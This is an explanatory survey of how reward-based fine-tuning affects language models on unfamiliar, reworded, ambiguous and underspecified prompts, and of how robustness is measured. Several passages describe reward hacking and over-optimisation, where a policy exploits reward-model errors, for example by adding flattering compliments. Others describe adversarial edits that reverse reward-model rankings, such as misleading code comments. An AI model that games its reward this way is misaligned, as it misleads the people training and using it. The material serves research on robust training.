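# How reward-based fine-tuning affects language models on unfamiliar and ambiguous prompts

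## Reward-based fine-tuning and the prompts that test it

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. A model trained only this way makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. They first give it example answers to imitate. Then, in reward-based fine-tuning, they use a measure of answer quality to make better answers more likely. The measure may come from people who compare answers, from a second model that predicts those people's judgments, or from a program that checks whether the solution to an equation is correct.

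Reward-based fine-tuning usually raises a model's scores on familiar kinds of prompt. But people also write prompts unlike those used in training. They ask about unusual topics, make typing errors, write ambiguous requests, and leave out facts that the answer depends on. Whether reward-based fine-tuning makes a model worse at such prompts is an open question, and answering it requires some knowledge of what each stage of training does.

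*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains why developers use rewards. Pretraining captures the statistics of language, but users want the model to meet particular goals, many of which nobody can define in writing. For humour, the paper's example, a developer can collect funny replies for the model to imitate, or ask people which of two replies is funnier and try to infer the standard behind their choices. Most developers now do some of both.

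### One model, stage by stage

Companies rarely publish full details of how they train their leading models, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, does. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data for every training stage, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. This section follows Olmo 3 Instruct 7B, a small model (7 billion adjustable numbers) that answers directly without writing out its reasoning first.

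Pretraining comes first. It used as much as 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of crawled text, including academic PDFs, and the only task was to predict the next token. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting base model as having a broad base of information and contextual understanding. But a base model has not been trained to answer questions, so it may continue a prompt instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", as if extending a list of questions. He also prompted a much larger base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It produced the right name, but then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and finally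 the calendar for 2009.

Olmo's team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in a later, 100-billion-token phase of the base model's training. Comparisons from before to after fine-tuning therefore start with a model that was already trained on some question-and-answer text.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to answer questions. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but now on prompts paired with good answers. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct had 2,152,112 such prompts, covering chat, mathematics, code, logic puzzles, safety and the use of software tools. Other language models wrote many of the answers. The team began this stage from a sister model that had already gone through SFT on about 2.3 million reasoning examples, because doing so improved results.

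Preference tuning comes next, and there are two main methods. The older is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI first fine-tuned the model on example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the rankings as a numerical score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Olmo 3 was trained with the newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO trains the language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected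 one.

Olmo's preference data cover 259,922 prompts, and many of the preferences come from models rather than people. For many pairs, the team took the preferred answer from a large model and the rejected one from a small model of the same family. For others, GPT-4.1 judged the answers. Both methods favoured length, and in about a fifth of the unfiltered pairs the preferred answer was longer by more than 500 tokens. Training on such pairs has the unintended effect of teaching a model to be long-winded, so the team capped the length difference at 100 tokens in the chat data.

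The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes several answers to each prompt, a verifier scores them, and the update makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. In mathematics, the verifier compares the result with a reference answer and gives 1 or 0. For code, it runs test cases, and for instructions such as a word limit, a program checks whether the answer complies. Olmo 3 Instruct was trained on 171,950 prompts at this stage. About 50,000 of them were general chat, where a language model gives the score because no program can decide what is right.

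Ettinger and colleagues report scores after each stage. The table shows a selection for the 7B Instruct model; higher is better throughout.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After preference tuning | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, scored by a model) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
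| PopQA (factual questions) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

Scores rise sharply in mathematics, where the verifier is strictest, but fall on PopQA. The scores alone don't show whether the model lost facts or only changed how it answers.

The KL penalty discourages a language model from moving away from a reference model, usually the one produced by SFT. This matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement, learned from limited data. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that it can assign wrong scores to text unlike anything in its training data, and a language model trained to score highly may end up producing exactly such text. With the penalty, an answer that the reference model would almost never give needs a high reward to offset the deduction. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), optimisation without the penalty can collapse onto a narrow set of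 high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. Developers choose the penalty's strength, and Lambert explains that a heavier one keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves less room to increase reward. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the penalty from their reinforcement learning stage and saw no instability or over-optimisation, perhaps because a program that checks a sum is harder to exploit than a learned reward model.

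### Four kinds of difficult prompt

An out-of-distribution prompt differs from the fine-tuning prompts in source, topic or format. InstructGPT's training prompts were mostly in English and very rarely concerned code, so a request to explain what a piece of code does was out-of-distribution for it. The request is clear, so the model should handle it as well as it handles familiar ones.

A prompt can also be unfamiliar because of its wording. "Waht is the captial of France" has the same answer as the correctly spelled version, and a good model gives it. Other rewordings change the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as preserving meaning if the correct answer stays the same and no information needed to reach it is lost. The changes it tests include typing errors, stray punctuation, added personas and paraphrases. They reduced models' average performance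 by as much as 21%, and leading commercial models of 2025 also did worse, though usually by less.

An ambiguous prompt has two or more reasonable readings that call for different answers. For example, "What is the population of Georgia?" could refer to the country, which has under 4 million people, or the American state, which has about 11 million. A single confident number is a poor response even when it happens to match what the user meant. The model should ask which Georgia the user means, or give both figures and label them. Real questions can have more readings than this one. The 575 ambiguous questions in *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) split into 2,460 unambiguous versions, an average of more than four each.

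An underspecified prompt lacks information that a correct answer needs. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "What's the capital" answered with "The capital is Paris," which its scoring instructions count as unacceptable. The line between underspecified and ambiguous prompts is blurry, but they often call for different replies. If a question about Georgia is ambiguous, one reply can cover both the country and the US state. Listing every capital in the world wouldn't be useful, so the model should ask which country the user means. If the user can't supply the missing information either, the honest course is to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer.

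Evaluators draw these distinctions slightly differently. When a prompt is underspecified, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts a clarifying question or a statement covering several perspectives. When a prompt is ambiguous, it accepts an answer to each reading, provided the model acknowledges the ambiguity. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which covers AI agents that carry out research tasks, distinguishes between agents that ask, agents that state an assumption and continue, and agents that show no sign of noticing a gap. Stating an assumption is often the most useful choice on a long task, because the user gets a result and can see what it depends on.

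No single habit suits all these prompts, because a model has to tell whether a change in wording matters. A model that always keeps its answer fixed will cope well with the misspelling "captial", but it will also still answer "Paris" when "of France" is removed from the question. Asking for clarification every time avoids that mistake but annoys users with unnecessary questions.

A model is brittle if it does well on familiar prompts but fails on prompts of these kinds. Romanou and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for sensitivity to wording, but the debate about fine-tuning concerns the broader sense. The definition requires success on familiar prompts because a model that can't do algebra at all will also fail on a misspelt algebra problem, and that failure isn't evidence about its robustness.

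### The suspected link

The case against reward-based fine-tuning runs like this. Training concentrates a model's answers on the kinds that earned reward, an effect known as narrowing. On familiar prompts that is a benefit, because those answers are mostly the right ones. On an unfamiliar prompt, the right response may be of a kind that training made rare, and the model gives its usual kind of answer instead. Mathematics shows how this might happen. Every problem in Olmo's verifiable training has a reference answer, so a reply that asks for a missing quantity scores 0, the same as a wrong number. Nothing in that part of the training rewards asking. (Other parts are less one-sided: the SFT data on tool use include refusals where information or tools were inadequate.)

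This hypothesis has two links, and the evidence for the first is better. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 answers per prompt from successive Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The finished Instruct model kept 34% of the base model's variety. The largest loss, 38% of the original variety, came from SFT, which trains the model to imitate examples and uses no reward. Preference tuning removed 23% and verifiable-reward training 5%. Models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average, though they were much less accurate. SFT doesn't always reduce variety, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that it left some models' answers too varied and others' too uniform, depending on the model and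 the data.

The second link, from narrowing to failure on unfamiliar prompts, is much harder to establish. Some of the lost variety is just wrong answers being removed. In the Olmo study, this explained over 90% of the drop on one coding benchmark but less than a fifth on a test of following instructions. Robustness can also improve while answers narrow. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, note earlier findings that preference tuning makes models less helpful outside the training domain. In their own experiments, the adaptation methods that best reduced this damage also made answers more uniform. A rival expectation is that models learn something general from rewards. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed instructions about code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, despite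 seeing very few of either in fine-tuning. GPT-3, its base model, usually didn't follow them without careful prompting.

When a fine-tuned model fails, fine-tuning may have created the weakness, left it in place, or made it visible. During RLHF, InstructGPT became worse than GPT-3 at several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Fine-tuning created those failures, and mixing in further training on pretraining text greatly reduced them. InstructGPT also sometimes went along with instructions that rested on a false premise. Fine-tuning may have left that weakness in place, since nothing suggests that GPT-3 was any better at objecting. Fine-tuning can also make an old weakness visible. Given "What's the capital", a base model may continue with more quiz questions. Once trained to answer, it may reply "Paris", which reveals that it never detected the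 missing country. A low score from a finished chatbot is compatible with all three cases, so telling them apart requires comparing checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning.

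## How robustness is measured

Besides the model itself, scores depend on the prompt format, the program or model that marks the answers, and whether the test questions appeared in the training data. Any of these can make a comparison unreliable by favouring one checkpoint over the other. Some large differences have nearly vanished when researchers marked the same answers in another way.

### Moving to a new domain

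One way to measure robustness is to fine-tune a model on one domain, such as mathematics, and test it on another, such as law. The generalisation gap is the model's score on the first domain minus its score on the second.

Suppose model A scores 60% in mathematics and 50% in law, while model B scores 85% and 65%. B has a larger gap between the two domains, 20 points compared with A's 10, but it is also 15 points better at law. If B is A after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning helped in both domains, and the gap grew because it helped more in mathematics. A growing gap is therefore not evidence of harm, which would mean a law score below the original 50%. The gap can also combine the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty, since the law questions may be harder.

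### Rewording the question

Another kind of test keeps the task and changes the words. Suppose a model scores 82%, 80%, 78%, 84% and 61% on five paraphrases of the same test. The standard deviation is about 9.2 points, and the spread between the best and worst wording is 23. One wording causes most of this: without the 61%, the standard deviation is 2.6 and the spread is 6. Spread also can't shrink as testers add paraphrases, so a spread over five wordings isn't comparable with one over twelve. (Some measures don't use accuracy at all. POSIX, for example, tracks how the probability of a given response changes with the wording.)

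Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions from two factual and two mathematical benchmarks, with random sampling switched off. Average accuracy usually moved by less than 5 points, but on up to 23% of questions, a model's result on the original wording differed from its most common result across all wordings. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on one set of mathematics problems by both measures, even though nearly 10% of the problems switched between right and wrong. These switches matter to someone who asks a question only once.

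Faghih and colleagues therefore also count how many questions a model gets right under every wording, and how many under at least one. Some models could answer about 30% more questions under at least one wording than under the original. The team takes this as a sign that the models have knowledge they don't reliably retrieve. Some of the gain may be luck, since more wordings give a model more chances to guess correctly.

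Brittlebench, a benchmark by Romanou and colleagues, separates the effect of wording from the effect of question difficulty. For each question, let p be the fraction of wordings that the model answers correctly. The variance due to wording is the average of p(1 − p) across questions, and the variance due to the questions is the variance of p. The brittleness score is the variance due to wording divided by the sum of the two. A model that scores 50% has a brittleness of 0 if it gets half the questions right under every wording, and 1 if it gets every question right under half the wordings.

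The score was around a half for most of the open-weight models tested and above a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because the score is a share, a model that makes few errors can still have a high score. The team ran each prompt only once, so some of the measured effect of wording may be random variation between runs.

All these measures assume that the paraphrases mean the same thing, which isn't always true. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) had language models write nine variations of each of 11,469 questions. One question was about the city where the Blue and White Niles meet, and a variation used "geographical location" instead of "city". Llama 3.1 answered the variation with "Sudan's confluence", which counted as an error because the expected answer was Khartoum. But the variation didn't specify a city, so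 this error is weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

Filtering out bad paraphrases is difficult too. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, had people check 4,452 machine-written paraphrases of five kinds, from swapped prepositions to a change of dialect. When told to switch a sentence between active and passive voice, the models sometimes left the voice unchanged or dropped content. Among the paraphrases that an automatic filter had accepted, human annotators approved 93% of the changes to a formal style but only 43% of the voice changes. Faghih and colleagues used two automatic filters and then had people check about 1,250 pairs, of which 92–98% passed, depending on the dataset.

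Machine-written paraphrases can also be too easy a test. In the tests by Romanou and colleagues, the worst word-level change, such as typing errors, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 points, while the worst paraphrase lowered it by 0.4. Models may handle paraphrases well, but a language model may also tidy up a question as it rewrites it, and real users' prompts are messier.

### Removing information

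To test how models handle underspecified and ambiguous prompts, researchers delete a fact from a solvable question or write a question with two readings. A model fails if it answers as though the fact were still there or the question had only one reading. The test also needs answerable questions, as in AbstentionBench, because otherwise a model that always refused would get a perfect score.

Suppose a test has 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, and a model abstains on 40 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones. Its abstention recall is 40%, because it abstained on 40 of the 100 unanswerable questions. Its precision is 80%, because 40 of its 50 abstentions were correct. Reporting only the precision would make the model look better than it is, because precision doesn't count the 60 unanswerable questions that the model answered.

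Precision also depends on what share of the questions can be answered, and in ordinary use most probably can. With 900 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, the same model would abstain correctly 40 times and needlessly 90 times. Its recall would still be 40%, but its precision would fall to 31%.

### Rigid scoring

Automatic scoring often depends on the form of an answer. Some programs search the text for an expected string. Others compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options and ignore what it writes. Either method can mark a correct answer as wrong. Word overlap, another common score, gives "Fifty years" only half credit if the reference answer is "50 years".

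Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from scoring of this kind. They tested seven chat models: four open models with 7–9 billion parameters, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They used 12 prompt templates on each of six benchmarks, which covered science questions, story comprehension, mathematics and short factual questions. They scored the results first with conventional methods, where these existed, and then with Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge, giving it the question, the reference answer and the model's response.

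The largest change was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under conventional scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, and it fell to half a point under the model judge. Model rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under every template.

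| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On MATH, conventional scoring did as well as a model judge because the scoring program recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. So the problem is rigid scoring, and using a model judge is only one way to fix it.

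Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 3,600 of the answers. The judge's marks agreed closely with theirs (a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), though agreement was lower on NarrativeQA, at 0.67. By the students' marks, only 73% of questions had the same result under all 12 templates, and only 52% did on GPQA Diamond, so some sensitivity to the template is real. The highest figure was 88%, for GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Much of that consistency probably came from being wrong every time, since the model got only about 16% of SimpleQA questions right in tests by Faghih and colleagues.

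The argument doesn't cover other kinds of sensitivity. The templates changed the instructions and layout around a question but not the wording of the question itself. Faghih and colleagues did reword the question, and found that many results changed. The template study also didn't test typing errors or missing information. Because every model in it was already fine-tuned, it can't show whether fine-tuning made models more or less sensitive.

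### Errors of model judges

A model judge is also prompted, so its verdicts may depend on the wording of its instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items, using two equivalent instructions for each. One asked, "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other asked whether the statement was accurate. They also repeated identical instructions to measure how often a judge's verdict changed anyway, and subtracted that noise from the result.

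Rewording the instruction had the largest effect when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It lowered a judge's agreement with itself by an average of 18 percentage points beyond its ordinary noise. The drop was about 6 points for judging factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses, and 3 for choosing the more relevant passage. After allowing for the tendency of judges from the same company to behave alike, the team was confident of a meaningful effect only for coherence and factual accuracy. A much smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that judgments varied between two equivalent prompts. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on 8 of 10 questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on 7 of 10.

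This doesn't undo the result of Hua and colleagues, because their judge only had to compare a response with a reference answer, which is easier than rating coherence, and people confirmed its marks. Judges may be less reliable on ambiguous prompts, which can have several good replies and no single reference answer, but none of these studies tested that.

### Questions seen in training

Benchmark questions circulate online, often with their answers, so they may end up in pretraining data. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly in 54.6% of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so it had almost certainly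 memorised many of the MATH-500 problems.

Memorisation can distort every kind of robustness test. It raises scores on the original questions, and if a paraphrase disrupts recall, the drop in score looks like sensitivity to wording. When a test removes information from a question, the model may fill in the missing part from memory.

Test problems that a model saw in training can make a useless reward look effective. Wu and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score. They then generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen, and only correct rewards gave steady improvement on these.

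Some developers now paraphrase test problems to check for memorisation. *Magenta* (2026), which describes a system that combines language models with the proof checker Lean, reports such a check on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition. Accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.7% for one model and from 80.0% to 70.0% for a smaller one. The test had 30 problems, so the first model lost one problem and the second lost three, too few to conclude much. A stronger test, as the paper notes, would be to change the numbers so that the correct answer also changes, since a memorised answer would then be wrong.

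### Comparing base models with fine-tuned ones

Chat models expect a template, a set of markers showing where the user's message ends and the reply begins. A base model may have seen little text in that format. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on MATH-500:

| Model | Without chat template | With chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 67.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (fine-tuned) | 72.8% | 72.2% |

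Fine-tuning seems to add 32 points with the template but only 5 without it. Researchers often give the original and fine-tuned models the same prompt, as *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) does to keep the comparison fair. But the comparison isn't fair if the prompt's format suits only one model. It's safer to test each model in both formats and report all four scores.

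Where a model writes its final answer can matter just as much. Reinforcement learning on mathematics often teaches a model to put its answer in a box, which the checking program looks for. In an example from *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026), a base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its fine-tuned version ends with a boxed B. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxed answers gives the base model no credit.

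Lyu tested four 7-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, along with their base models, on multiple-choice questions mostly from other subjects. With scoring programs copied from public code, the fine-tuned models scored 22.5 points higher than their base models on average. When Lyu rescored the same answers with a program that also accepts answers outside a box, the gain was 4.0 points, so 82% of the apparent improvement came from a change in answer format. The share was 77% when language models scored the responses instead of the program.

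The size of the effect varies a lot. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a different method, format explained only about 2% of the gain, though with wide uncertainty. The 82% also can't be applied to published results, because Lyu chose the prompts and paired the scoring programs with these benchmarks himself. Still, his result shows that rigid scoring can err in either direction. It made chat models look fragile in the study by Hua and colleagues, and in Lyu's it made fine-tuned models look better at unfamiliar subjects than they were.

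Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, try to remove such advantages by giving every model some practice at the task before testing it. On reasoning tasks, the difference between fine-tuned and base models then largely disappears. They conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. However, the practice is itself reinforcement learning, so the test no longer measures the original base model. The result suggests that base models can catch up quickly, but a user who asks an unfamiliar question gets a model that hasn't practiced the task. Rescoring saved answers, as Lyu did, avoids this problem because it leaves both models unchanged.

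## How reward models judge unfamiliar text

In RLHF, a reward model's scores determine which answers training makes more likely. Most of the answers it scores are new, and as training changes the language model, they become less like the answers people originally compared.

### Learning from pairs of answers

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. That number is the reward. The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. To turn rewards into predicted preferences, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

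P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose A has a reward of 2.0 and B has 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is about 82%. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.20 if people chose A and 1.70 if they chose B. If they chose B, the update lowers A's reward and raises B's. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82%.

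The formula doesn't record why people preferred an answer. If the preferred answers are mostly longer, as they were in Olmo's unfiltered pairs, a reward model can reduce its penalty by scoring long answers highly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes features that make an answer good, such as accuracy, from features that merely accompany good answers in the data, such as length or formatting. A reward model can do well on familiar text by relying on either kind, because the two usually occur together there, but they may not in unfamiliar text. A model that relies on length may then score a long wrong answer above a short correct one.

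Reinforcement learning can make an occasional error of this kind more frequent. Suppose one answer in a hundred opens with a compliment to the user, and the reward model overrates compliments. Those answers score above average, so the update makes compliments more common, and the next batch contains more of them. Errors on answers that the language model almost never writes matter much less. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified model, such errors have a negligible effect over a limited period of training.

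Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training pushes too hard on an imperfect reward. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. At first the large model's score rose too, but later it fell while the language model continued to move away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, the large model's score followed the curve

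R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model has moved, and α and β are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, while a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. The same curve also fits DPO, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

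Over-optimisation can occur even on familiar prompts, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it gets worse as the language model drifts from the reward model's training data.

### Small edits that reverse a ranking

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested reward models on edited versions of RewardBench, a standard test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse answer. They used 28 kinds of edit that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some edits used fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitated everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech recognition mistakes. A third group targeted code, mathematics or safety. Most edits applied equally to both answers, so even an edit that made the text uglier gave no reason to change the ranking.

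The team tested ten of the top reward models on RewardBench as of December 2024, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Seven output a score for each answer, and three compare the two answers directly. The table shows how often three of the ten models ranked the better answer first, before and after an edit. Guessing would give 50%.

| Edit | Skywork-Reward 8B | Skywork-Reward 27B | Skywork-Critic 70B |
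|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Typing errors (neighbouring keys) | 91% → 87% | 83% → 66% | 92% → 90% |
| Prompt in a simple letter cipher | 91% → 66% | 79% → 60% | 95% → 86% |
| Swapped formats in mathematics | 95% → 73% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| Misleading comments in code | 93% → 22% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |

For the last row, the team added the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Accuracy fell below 50% for eight of the ten reward models, and to 10% for one of them. When both programs had "# bad" on every line, accuracy changed by 7 points or less for eight of the ten. So the comments lowered accuracy mainly when they differed between the two programs, and they often outweighed the code.

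The mathematics row shows that reward models can use formatting as a shortcut on RewardBench. In the benchmark's mathematics problems, correct answers always appear in a box and wrong answers always follow a heading. Swapping the two formats left the mathematics unchanged but lowered the 8B model's score by 23 points.

Ordinary noise did less damage than misleading comments, which are designed to fool the model. Typos involving neighbouring keys lowered accuracy by at most 17 points, and one model's accuracy rose by 6. Some of the loss from paraphrasing may come from faulty paraphrases, since the team checked only a few by hand. Still, of the seven models that output scores, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 edits. Rewards sometimes changed a lot even when the ranking of responses didn't, which could make reinforcement learning less stable.

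To fix the problem, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained a new reward model with a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the scores of an answer and its paraphrase. They compared it with a reward model trained the same way but without the penalty.

| RewardBench category | Original text, standard → repaired | Edited text, standard → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% |
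| Chat Hard (subtler differences) | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning (code and mathematics) | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% |

On Chat Hard, the repair reduced the drop in accuracy caused by editing from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that reduction came from lower accuracy on the original text, while accuracy on edited text rose by 3.6 points. On safety, the repaired model was less accurate on both the original and the edited text. The team argues that accuracy on edited text is the better guide, because models may have overfitted to the original benchmark.

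The repair also worked on edits that weren't used in training. On Chat Hard, the average drop from edits other than paraphrasing fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points, while the drop from paraphrasing barely changed (6.6 to 6.4).

### New prompts and new answers

A reward model may encounter an unfamiliar prompt, an unfamiliar answer, or both. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) tested a reward model trained to compare English summaries. Its accuracy was 72.3% on English text. Translating only the prompts into French, Spanish or German lowered it to an average of 70.3%, while translating only the summaries lowered it to 65.7%. Translating both lowered it to 64.4%.

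The team also measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When a well-calibrated reward model is 80% confident in its rankings, 80% of them are correct. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14.5 points on English text. It rose to 20.0 with translated summaries but fell to 10.8 with translated prompts.

In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced random words. When they changed a few words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they changed more words, confidence fell as well. Slightly unfamiliar answers may therefore be riskier than very unfamiliar ones, because the reward model's confidence gives less warning of an error.

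Replacing the prompt with random words lowered the reward model's accuracy less than the team expected, which suggests that the model based its scores mostly on the answer. That would be a serious weakness on ambiguous prompts, where the same answer can be right or wrong depending on the question. "Which Georgia do you mean?" is a good answer to a question about Georgia's population, but a poor one if the user has already mentioned Atlanta.

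The study covers only one reward model and one kind of task, and the team doesn't claim that scrambled words represent real prompts. A new domain also isn't always a problem, because a reward model trained by Kirk and colleagues kept most of its accuracy on one.

### The reward model inside DPO

A language model trained with DPO can also act as a reward model. Its implicit reward for an answer is

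r = β log(π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt))

where π is the trained model's probability, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is a positive constant. The reward is high for answers that training made more likely and low for those it made less likely.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a separately trained reward model. They trained both kinds on the same preference data, using three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested them on data from the same source and from five others. On the familiar source, the two were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On new sources, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average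 and 7% lower at worst. The implicit model was also less accurate when the team changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the answers.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) argues that an implicit reward depends heavily on exact words. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal representation of an answer, which tends to be similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward comes from the probabilities of particular tokens, and training that makes one phrase more likely can make a synonym less likely.

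To test this, Razin and colleagues wrote four answers that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to score agreement higher. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit model's accuracy was still 100%, while the implicit model's was about 2%, meaning it ranked disagreement higher almost every time.

The results were less extreme with real preference data. After training on general chat, explicit models usually did better on paraphrased or translated answers, but implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code. So a change of wording seems to hurt implicit rewards more reliably than a change of subject, though Lin and colleagues' result on news articles shows that some new subjects hurt them too.

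A language model with a poor implicit reward may still write good answers, because ranking two answers and writing a good one are different tasks. A poor implicit reward matters more in iterative DPO, where a reward model chooses the preferred answers for each new round of training. Lin and colleagues ran two rounds with a 2-billion-parameter model. Its win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval rose from 10.1% to 13.9% when an explicit reward model chose the preferred answers, but reached only 11.1% when the model's own implicit reward was used.

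### Do robust reward models produce robust language models?

In several experiments, better reward models led to better language models. But none of these experiments tested whether the language models handled reworded, ambiguous or underspecified prompts better, so the claim that a reward model's robustness carries over to the language model trained with it remains unproven.

Reward models are still easy to fool. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes small edits that reverse their rankings. In one example, the edits add a warning to the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence and a reassuring sentence to the wrong date. The paper also tests paraphrases, repeatedly rewriting the words that most affect the score until the ranking flips. This test shows that some paraphrases can flip a ranking, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewording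 does. As a fix, the paper proposes suppressing the internal features that such edits activate, which requires no retraining.

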